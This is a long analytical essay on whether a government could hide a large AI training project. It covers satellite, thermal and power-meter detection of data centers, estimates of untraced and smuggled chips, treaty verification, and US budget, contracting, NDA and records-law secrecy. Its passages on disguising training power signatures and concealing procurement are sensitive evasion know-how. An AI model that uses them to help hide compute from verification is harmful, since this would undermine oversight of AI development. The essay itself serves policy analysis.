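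Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry shows how closely outsiders can follow a site in a country that publishes little about it. Land clearing began in October 2023. By February 2025 the first building was structurally complete, and in June Epoch's analysts judged it to be running because some of its cooling tower fans showed colored smears. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a smear in the image. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapor above the towers. When a second building opened that spring, they also saw cars parked outside.

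But nobody had to discover Horinger, because an official ceremony marked the start of work and local authorities have since announced other milestones. Nobody would announce a secret site, so a searcher without a lead would have to pick it out from thousands of industrial buildings. Outsiders could therefore very probably identify the billion-dollar site if they were shown a picture of it, but the evidence that they would find it without a tip is much weaker.

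Newer chips raise the threshold above 10,000 H100-equivalents. With the chips used in the third building at Google's Omaha site, 10 MW for computing equipment would support about 14,000. A government could also spread its chips over several smaller sites. Each would be less conspicuous, but the government would need more buildings and utility contracts, more people would know about at least one site, and the chips would have to work together over long-distance links.

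### Sites that someone tries to hide

Hiding one sign of a data center often creates another. An operator that generates its own electricity keeps the load out of the utility's records, but it then needs fuel and turbines, and outsiders can count the turbines from a plane, as they did at Colossus. Putting the site inside a heavily guarded base keeps visitors out, but the guards attract attention, as they did near Beijing.

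An underground site hides the building itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that sensors for vibration and other physical signals, which governments already use to find underground construction, could help locate one. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious because the sensors have to be near the site, which makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. An operator could also dampen the vibrations. The digging would probably be easier to notice, unless it looked like ordinary mining.

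Putting a data center under the sea looks like a poor way to hide it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that outsiders would have the best chance of spotting such a site while ships were laying its power cables or retrieving broken machines. They consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings much easier ways to hide computing. The industrial building worries them most, because deliveries and staff coming and going would look normal.

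### Heat and electricity

Some satellites can photograph the heat that a data center gives off. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels (SatVu, 2025). SatVu says the image shows which cooling systems and substations were operating. Thermal images from Landsat 8, an older public satellite, have pixels 100 meters across, so a small data center would fill only one or two of them.

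Scher and Thiergart expect a working data center to stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. An office, by contrast, warms up in the morning, and a warehouse's temperature changes with the weather. Steady heat could therefore reveal a data center in a plain building, or show that an apparently unfinished one is already in use. They think governments could start using this method within a year. But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and its chips run day and night and give off heat just as AI chips do. A thermal image can therefore show that a building is full of busy computers, but not what they are computing.

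Electricity records have the same weakness. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night. At 10 MW it would stand out among a utility's customers, but so would other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An investigator would also need the utility's help, which a foreign rival is unlikely to get.

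The records are more useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 30 MW all night should raise questions. For a secret government site, engineers at the local utility are best placed to ask those questions, but the government can require them to keep quiet.

Internet traffic is even less useful for finding data centers. The heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Traffic in and out is modest and irregular, and an operator can disconnect the training network from the internet altogether.

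### Knowing the building but not its use

After finding a building, an analyst has to establish whether it is a data center, whether it runs AI, who uses it and what for. Images help less at each step. In May 2024, free images showed two fenced construction yards at Ajman, five months before Khazna announced the project, but outsiders could not have known what the yards were for.

Cooling equipment can help identify AI data centers. At Horinger, workers cleared three zones at the same time, but only two later got cooling equipment on the scale that AI needs, so Epoch treats only those two as AI sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can generally distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Images also can't show how full a building is. Epoch's estimate of computing power at Horinger therefore depends on a report that about 76% of the rack space in the area is occupied.

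Users are even harder to identify, because companies' contracts for renting out chips are often secret. Photographs would not reveal that a government had rented part of a commercial site, since the building would look the same whoever was using it.

A power meter could reveal more, because training makes a data center's power draw rise and fall regularly, about once a second. The chips work hard on a batch of data, then draw less power while they exchange results before the next batch. Chips answering users' questions don't produce this regular cycle, because requests arrive at all times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for the cycle.

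The difficulty is that the beat speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog. So they borrowed a method that navies use to follow submarine noise. It cuts five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power pulses at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. It then looks for the best path through the pieces, using this score:

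score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps taken) / number of pieces

Strength is the logarithm of how far a frequency stands out from the typical level in that piece. A step is a shift of one-sixteenth of a pulse per second. A real beat drifts slowly, so its path loses few points for steps and keeps a high score. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps from moment to moment, and a path that follows it loses points for every jump.

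In simulations, the detector recognized at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it varied moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

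Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the beat, most of which failed. Adding random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute windows, at a setting that made training take more than two and a half times as long. Varying the amount of work in each cycle was more effective. The best version hid 73% of the windows without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from the same data. In a small experiment, it needed 93% more computing to learn as much, or 81% more after careful tuning. When the detector watched for a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it still caught 87% of these runs.

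For the billion-dollar site, a 93% penalty would cut useful computing power from 30,000 H100-equivalents to about 15,500, so a 100-day training run would take more than six months. A government might well accept that slowdown to avoid discovery.

These numbers come from a mathematical model of a data center, and the learning penalty comes from a tiny language model trained on a single chip. The detector also reacts to any regular cycle, not just those from training. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could completely smooth out the power swings from training, and data centers may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid. An inspector could respond by putting the meter between the chips and the battery.

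All of this requires a trusted meter at the site. A treaty could provide one at a data center that a government had declared, where the question is what the chips are doing. The method is useless for a site that nobody knows about until someone finds it. Ordinary electricity meters wouldn't be enough, since many record only every 15 minutes or so.

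## Estimates of how much computing power could go untraced

Someone who can't find a hidden building can instead count the AI chips that factories have made, subtract those with known owners, and see how many are left. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend this approach because a country that had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, with each cluster drawing only about 6 MW.

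Counting advanced AI chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, because the plant would be too large and complex. The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen could eventually weaken that argument.

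### Chips with known owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public attempt to count AI chips by owner. Epoch estimates how many chips were sold from chip designers' reported revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers, then checks some of the results against their spending on equipment and buildings.

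Some buyers disclose enough for a closer estimate. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had 850 MW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that capacity into a number of chips, added those CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, and got 852,000 H100-equivalents. The installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

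Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, though they write "chips". According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding CoreWeave's 852,000 and the 550,000 that Epoch gives for xAI brings the total to 15.7 million, so the traced chips are those of seven large American companies.

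Of the other 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of the second group. It also includes US national laboratories and firms that buy their own chips, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The largest actual hidden cluster, if one exists, is probably much smaller, since most of the unexplained chips are likely to be in the server rooms of companies that nobody has asked about their hardware.

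The figure is unreliable even as an upper limit. If Epoch's total were 5% too low, it would be missing another million H100-equivalents. The count also leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Most importantly, Epoch tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. If a government rented chips from Microsoft, Epoch would still count them as Microsoft's, so a secret project could run entirely on chips with a known owner.

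### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have tried to estimate how many get through anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

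Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It first used indictments and news reports to list alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Another 111,000 H100-equivalents come from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

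Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling investigators and journalists detect. Its central guess is 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find similar rates. It considers a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, but 1.5 million at 10% and less than 190,000 at 80%.

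The second method starts from sales inside China, where selling the banned chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Epoch combined the two estimates and gave the first more weight. The result is still close to the higher figure because both estimates include a small chance of very large totals, which raises the average.

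Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale, but CNAS considers those claims patchy and probably unreliable.

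C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how some of the chips travel. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers with no credentials as chip dealers had bundled them into much larger contracts. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists one contract for a facial recognition server, part of a "smart classroom" project at Minzu University. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of owners who may have ties to China.

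C4ADS found roughly 500 chips in all, if the chips in those shipments cost about $30,000 each, as the universities paid. That is about a thousandth of the 466,000 physical chips in Epoch's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Its work is good evidence of the routes but weak evidence of the total.

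The billion-dollar site's 30,000 H100-equivalents would be about 5% of Epoch's median estimate, so the smuggling market is large enough to supply such a site, but buying the chips discreetly would be harder. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that rate, a government would need 40 to 60 orders to collect 12,000 B300s. Dealers also talk to outsiders, and reporters from The Wall Street Journal reached 25 of them. Bigger orders attract the manufacturer's attention, and Nvidia insisted on inspecting the site for a $120 million order.

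### A hidden project under a treaty

Governments would have a stronger reason to hide chips if they had signed a treaty limiting AI. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict large training runs and have inspectors track AI chips. Monitoring would start at clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s, which are far too small to show up in any global count.

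The most detailed estimate of how much computing power a country could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its *AI 2027* scenario. On July 9, 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's new proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would send all new chips to data centers that the other could inspect, and existing chips would be tracked down and brought under inspection.

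The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could keep out of this system. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. With 80% confidence, it estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

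These percentages look small because the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, ten times Epoch's count for the end of 2025. They amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The scenario itself uses 500,000, near the low end of that range. The range covers only what China could divert and doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

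In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the United States could trace chips. Most are in giant data centers, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to others. He says this would account for 98.5% of the world's chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents are used openly for AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. The AI Futures Project would worry much more about hidden projects if the agreement began late, when AI was already speeding up its own development.

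This accounting leaves out ordinary phones and computers. A later post on Alexander's blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, gives Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could secretly take over that many devices.

A hidden project needs algorithms as well as chips, and in the discussion of *AI 2040* several critics worried more about the algorithms. If researchers discovered a much more efficient training method, a small hidden cluster might be enough. The AI Futures Project would restrict algorithmic research and let the open projects grow mainly by adding chips, because new methods, unlike data centers, can leak to a hidden project. Another critic asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Its small share of chips would slow it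 down, but that is a weaker safeguard than a ban that inspectors can enforce.

Others would rather limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. One participant thought that this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. But if the open projects had fewer chips, a hidden stock would matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be insignificant under Plan A, but it might be a serious competitor if governments had shut down most chip production.

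The model may also overstate the danger. A government frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal might not want to cheat, although each side could still gain an advantage by doing so. One critic put the chance that spies would discover a hidden project at over 70%, and said that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs more than a decade would run out of working chips unless it could replace them.

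The number of sites would also be a problem, because people at any one of them could reveal the project. With 5,000 B300 chips at each site, China would need about 40 sites for the scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents and about 120 for the median of 1.5 million. The AI Futures Project expects that someone would very likely detect even the smaller project before 2040.

### Buying chips at home

A government can buy chips from its own companies without smuggling, as an American agency could from Nvidia or a Chinese agency from Huawei. Neither purchase would look suspicious in Epoch's count. The American chips might appear under a cloud company or among "other" owners, while Epoch assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers without saying which ones. The billion-dollar site would hold 0.15% of the chips in the worldwide count, far too few to show up as a discrepancy. A foreign intelligence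 service would learn more from one salesperson who knew about the order than from the global total.

This advantage disappears if the project is large enough. The full national effort that Berg and Ho imagined would have 27 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Number of billion-dollar sites it would fill |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden project in the *AI 2040* scenario | 500,000 | 17 |
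| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 22 |
| No known owner at the end of 2025 | About 1 million | 33 |
| Chips China could divert before a treaty (median) | 1.5 million | 50 |
| Full US national project | 27 million | 900 |

Berg and Ho got their figure by projecting Nvidia's sales forward and assuming the United States would keep its share of the world's AI chips. The hardware would cost about $230 billion a year. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than the 5.7 New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could find that much because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027. Such a project could hardly be secret, because the government would have to take over most of the chips American companies were using or had ordered.

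Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A hidden project with 1.5 million would have been a serious competitor then, but it would be a much weaker one in 2029 if the world's stock of computing power grows as fast as *AI 2040* assumes.

### Would a government hide the project?

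None of these estimates gives the chance that a government would try. At a 2025 workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated a related probability, that of a government-led project building the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Such a system would let a leading team working on algorithms do ten weeks of research in one. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

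On average, the participants estimated a 34% chance that a government-led project would be first, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%, assuming that someone in the United States would build such a system by 2035. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants thought the most likely form was a group of labs led by the government (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%). If a government-led project came first, they gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project would be first.

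The participants did not forecast a hidden project or estimate the chance of secrecy, and a consortium of well-known labs would be difficult to conceal. Their answers hardly changed during three hours of discussion, which suggests that the evidence didn't settle much. They had a list of 35 past American innovations to help them, but the government had led 78% of the megaprojects on it and only 23% of the AI developments. Their forecast therefore depends a lot on whether advanced AI is more like a megaproject or like those earlier AI developments.

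The participants mentioned fear of China as a reason for the government to take over. The same fear could lead it to hide the project, to avoid provoking a Chinese one or inviting sabotage. But hiding a project's existence means giving up much of what a government can offer, such as huge public funding, priority with suppliers and open recruitment. Without a treaty, an American government would probably do better to build openly and keep the methods and results secret. A Chinese government has more reason to hide its hardware, because American sanctions can cut off its suppliers, as may have happened with the missing supercomputers. Under a treaty, either government would have to hide a forbidden project completely.

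The government may also need to hide only the last steps. Companies could build the data centers and do most of the research in public, with private money, and the government could step in shortly before the result became decisive. The workshop gave a 4% chance that the government would nationalize a company partway through building the system. After a late takeover, fewer people would have to keep the secret, and for less time, but the company's own staff would know that something had changed, and rivals might already have stolen the earlier work. The chips would be in publicly known buildings and would still belong to the same company, so neither satellite pictures nor a chip count would reveal the takeover.

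## Budgets, laws and contracts that limit disclosure

An agency that buys its chips domestically doesn't have to smuggle them, but it still has to request money, sign contracts and pay invoices. Officials can seldom avoid creating this paperwork, but American law lets them hide most of it by limiting who may read it.

Suppose the Defense Department wants the billion-dollar computing site and makes it an unacknowledged special access program, so that even its existence is classified. The department acquires land for the site through another company and hires a contractor to build it. The table shows who would learn something at each step.

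| Step | Who knows | What record exists | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Program managers, Pentagon and White House budget officials | A classified description with costs by year | A vague budget line or a total |
| Approval | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, special access offices, defense committees | A notice to Congress, at least 30 days before the start | Nothing |
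| Vote | Committee members and a few of their staff | A classified annex to the spending bill | A total |
| Contract | A contracting officer and the companies invited to bid | A written reason for limiting competition, the contract, its security terms | Usually nothing |
| Land and permits | A land agent, county officials, the utility | A deed, permits, nondisclosure agreements | An unfamiliar company's name and a large building |
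| Delivery | The contractor, chip and server companies, shippers | Orders, serial numbers, shipping papers | Slightly higher sales at the chip company |
| Payment | Cleared finance staff and auditors | Invoices and accurate secret accounts | A combined or altered figure |

### The budget

Congress attaches classified annexes to its defense and intelligence bills, and members read them in secure rooms. The public mostly gets totals. For fiscal 2024, the government disclosed $76.5 billion for national intelligence programs and $29.8 billion for military intelligence. A billion-dollar site would have been less than 1% of the combined $106.3 billion.

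The money could also be placed elsewhere in the published budget. Some lines have no description beyond "Classified Programs". In recent years the Air Force's budget has included more than $40 billion that the Air Force doesn't control, and analysts believe most of it goes to intelligence agencies. Readers can tell that secret spending exists and roughly how much there is, but not what specific amounts are spent on.

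The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) describes an accounting standard that lets agencies misstate past spending in their public financial statements, reporting money spent on one item as if it had gone to another. Agencies must keep separate, accurate books for auditors with clearances. *Classified Activities*, from FASAB, the board that wrote the standard, says these changes must not affect an agency's net results. An agency could report a billion dollars' worth of chips under vehicle maintenance, but it couldn't leave the billion out of its total costs.

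The Pentagon's inspector general objected that this would neither protect secrets effectively nor serve the public. Kearney & Company, an accounting firm, wanted agencies to black out secret figures instead of publishing wrong ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). Kearney had a good point, because readers can see when a figure has been blacked out but not when it is false.

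### Who in Congress hears about it

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs the Pentagon's special access programs. The department can't start one until 30 days after it notifies the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses and the appropriators' defense subcommittees. The section also calls for yearly reports giving each program's description, milestones, past costs and expected future costs. A 2016 law ended many recurring reports to Congress after 2021, and a note to section 119 lists these yearly reports among them. The list doesn't include the 30-day notice, and the Pentagon's current rules still provide for reports to the committees.

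Those rules, in the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), distinguish three degrees of secrecy:

- Officials may admit that an **acknowledged** program exists, but its technologies and methods stay classified.
- They may not confirm an **unacknowledged** program to anyone without authorization. All members of the defense committees can still have access to it.
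- A **waived** program is an unacknowledged one for which the Secretary of Defense has also set aside the normal reporting to Congress.

Normally, only each committee's chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager have access to a waived program. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight legislators with access, about as many as the seven whom Roosevelt's officials told about the atomic bomb. Including staff, at least 16 people have access across the four main defense committees.

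The statute's waiver clause lets the Secretary withhold information from the reports if he gives it to the committee leaders, but the clause doesn't mention the 30-day notice. Congress should therefore receive at least a brief notice before even the most secret Pentagon program begins.

Moving the project to another agency wouldn't remove this requirement. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has similar reporting duties under *50 USC 2426* (OpenJurist). If no such law covers an agency, another provision of the U.S. Code forbids it to spend money on a secret program until its head has briefed congressional leaders.

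### Money without vouchers

The CIA could buy the site with less paperwork. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, it may ignore the ordinary laws on spending government money. For confidential purposes, the director can account for spending by signing a certificate of the amount, while an ordinary voucher would also identify the seller and the goods. This power let Richard Bissell mail a check for the U-2 to a designer's home. The same statute covers buying land and constructing buildings.

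With White House approval, other agencies may transfer funds to the CIA regardless of the usual limits on moving appropriations, as Counsel Stack's *General authorities* sets out. But under a 1993 provision reproduced by OpenJurist, the CIA and the Pentagon must notify the appropriations committees before shifting money to an intelligence activity different from the one they justified to Congress.

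Since December 2022 the director has also had to tell four congressional panels about any "novel and significant" expenditure within 30 days. Congress didn't define the phrase, but an amendment in PolicyRisk's *§3510 Appropriations* gave the director until mid-June 2026 to define it. A first billion-dollar AI site should qualify under any sensible definition, but the director chooses the wording, and the CIA can spend the money before the director gives notice.

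Federal auditors have little power to disclose secret spending. *31 USC 3524* (OpenJurist) lets them examine spending that agencies account for only by certificate, but they may report the results only to the President or the agency head, and to certain committees if a discrepancy remains. The law does not affect the CIA's own power to account for spending by certificate.

A certificate simplifies only the government's side of the purchase. Nvidia or a server maker would still need an order and a delivery address and would have to record the sale in its books, and its sales staff would remember a customer who wanted 12,000 chips.

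### The contract

Under the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, federal agencies normally have to announce contracts worth more than $20,000 in advance. The regulation's *5.202 Exceptions* (2026) lets them skip the notice on national security grounds only if officials conclude that any wording would reveal what the agency needs, and that revealing it would compromise national security. It isn't enough that the work involves classified information. An agency that only wants to hide what its computers are for might therefore have to publish a vague notice about computing equipment.

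An agency may also limit competition for national security reasons. It still has to justify this in writing and approach as many suppliers as practicable, according to SamSearch's *FAR 6.302-6*. Each company that bids and loses learns something about the project. The Pentagon can avoid most of these rules with an "other transaction", a flexible agreement often used for prototypes. It used one for its 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

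The winning contractor's contract includes a standard form that lists which information is classified, what clearances staff need and where they may do the work. A common clause also forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without permission. The contractor passes these terms on to subcontractors who handle classified information. A generator company that receives only an ordinary order may have no duty to keep it secret.

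The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency normally inspects how contractors protect secrets. For a special access program, the Secretary of Defense or his deputy can approve a "carve-out", which removes the agency from that role. Under the 2024 rules, every Pentagon component that still uses the agency for these programs must designate another security office by July 2029. As a result, fewer outsiders know about a program, and the component running the program picks the office that inspects it.

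The government could avoid building a new site by using one of its contractor-run laboratories. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, for example, and a nonprofit partnership runs Los Alamos, both on federal land and with federal money. Such a laboratory already has guards, staff with security clearances, heavy power lines and a history of buying supercomputers. Its operator can buy hardware through a subcontract, using its own purchasing system, so the purchase need not appear as a new federal contract. Some of the operator's files also fall outside public records law, depending on who owns them under the contract. The laboratory and its operating contract are publicly known, so this arrangement hides only the purchase. The NSA's codebreaking computer at Oak Ridge had much the same protection.

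### Shell companies and silent counties

Anyone building secretly outside a government site wouldn't have to invent a reason for discretion, because commercial developers already hide who they are. Wisconsin Watch's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals* describes a case that closely matches the imagined purchase, in which officials in the small city of Beaver Dam kept a $1 billion Meta data center hidden for more than a year, although the proposal covered 520 acres.

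Developers often begin with a shell company, which holds property while keeping the owner's name out of the records. Delaware and Nevada let people form such companies without naming the owners. In Arkansas, two Delaware companies stood in for Google, and one applied for permits on its behalf, according to Quartz (2026).

Nondisclosure agreements can keep landowners and local officials from discussing a project. In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser, a Kentucky doctor, $10 million for his 250-acre farm. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not give its name or his own. Grosser could have learned a little more by signing an agreement not to discuss the project, but he refused. NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that, in most of them, local officials had signed such agreements and dealt with apparent shell companies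 (Kainz, 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*).

NBC's cases weren't a random sample, and according to KANW (2026), it is hard to know how common the agreements are nationally. A Virginia study that Kainz cites found them in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centers. Eric Bonds, who led the study, thinks that is an undercount because some localities may not treat the agreements as public records.

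Many nondisclosure agreements require a local government to release as little as the law allows and to warn the company before answering a records request. In Louisiana, Meta made everyone involved in negotiations over its Hyperion data center sign the company's own agreement, according to Type Investigations' *A Muzzle on Elected Officials* (2026). The state has a separate standard agreement for officials. Kentucky law goes further and exempts records about a company's possible location from disclosure until the company's interest becomes public.

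Companies have ordinary reasons to keep data center plans secret. A Visa data center executive told Bisnow that the price of land rises sharply once the seller knows who is buying, and developers also worry about rivals. Ralph Hennessy, a local official who signed a nondisclosure agreement, told NPR that the developer had required it and that such agreements are legal, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). A government buyer could give the same explanations without seeming odd.

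The secrecy often fails anyway. In Mason County, where Grosser lives, the developer remained unnamed, but the regional power cooperative's records showed that a new customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts by 2031. Near Tucson, a county memo leaked to a local news site identified Amazon as the company behind the $3.6 billion "Project Blue". One county supervisor, Matt Heinz, said he hadn't known the agreement covered him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it.

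Secrecy can also attract the attention it is supposed to prevent. Tucson residents built a calculator to estimate how much water and power Project Blue would need, and the city council rejected the project. In Saint Charles, Missouri, thousands of people opposed a data center whose backer they couldn't identify, and the developers withdrew. An intelligence agency would struggle to keep a project going against a campaign like that, even if nobody suspected a government role.

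Nondisclosure agreements for data centers are becoming harder to get. Pima County, which includes Tucson, now ends them 90 days before a vote, and Big Rapids Township in Michigan forbids its officials to sign them on matters of public interest. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* lists bills in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois. Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* reports that some states have started banning the agreements and that Microsoft is backing away from them.

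A commercial nondisclosure agreement usually has to last only until the company announces its project, but a secret agency would need people to stay silent for as long as the site ran. The agency could threaten them with prison instead of a lawsuit, but only if it first told them they were handling government secrets.

### Renting instead of building

An agency that rents computing power does not need to buy land. The cloud company already owns the building and the chips, so the county and the utility see nothing new unless the company expands. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified AI work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026).

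Company accounts may also reveal little. Under American accounting rules, a listed company must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but it need not name the customer. Amazon's cloud business alone takes in more than $100 billion a year, so a customer spending $1 billion a year would be far below the threshold. At CoreWeave, which had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, the same customer would account for about a fifth. Investors would see that figure and try to work out who the customer was.

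Top secret work is harder to disguise because cloud companies run it in separate facilities for cleared customers and advertise that these facilities exist. Outsiders therefore know that some agency is using the computers, but not which agency, how much computing it uses, or what for.

### What records requests can reach

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but several exemptions protect secrets. The Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that any records exist, best protects a hidden site. In 1976, an appeals court accepted this response in principle, as long as the agency publicly explained its reasons in as much detail as it safely could. The agency must also use it consistently, because if it denied having records about empty fields but refused to confirm or deny having them about a real site, the refusal would reveal the site.

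A secret program loses part of this legal protection once a president or CIA director talks about it publicly. In 2013 the same court ruled that the CIA couldn't refuse to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because senior officials had already discussed the subject.

The Pentagon had announced Project Maven, which used AI to help identify objects in drone video. But when the reporter Sam Biddle asked in 2018 for records of Google's work on it, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. It relied mainly on a law protecting "critical infrastructure security information", which The Intercept noted mostly concerns physical things such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. A Pentagon official argued that details of Maven could help an adversary disrupt military operations and endanger lives. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists doubted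 that all 5,000 pages were too sensitive to release, and thought the exemption tempted agencies because it spared them a detailed review.

Biddle sued in May 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Biddle v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2023). In September 2024, six and a half years after the records request, the judge found the Pentagon's explanation too brief and general for him to decide whether the law applied (Blutstein, *Court opinion issued Sept. 13, 2024*, 2024). But he didn't order the Pentagon to release the pages. He denied both sides' motions for judgment and left them free to try again (Mealey's, *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says*, 2024).

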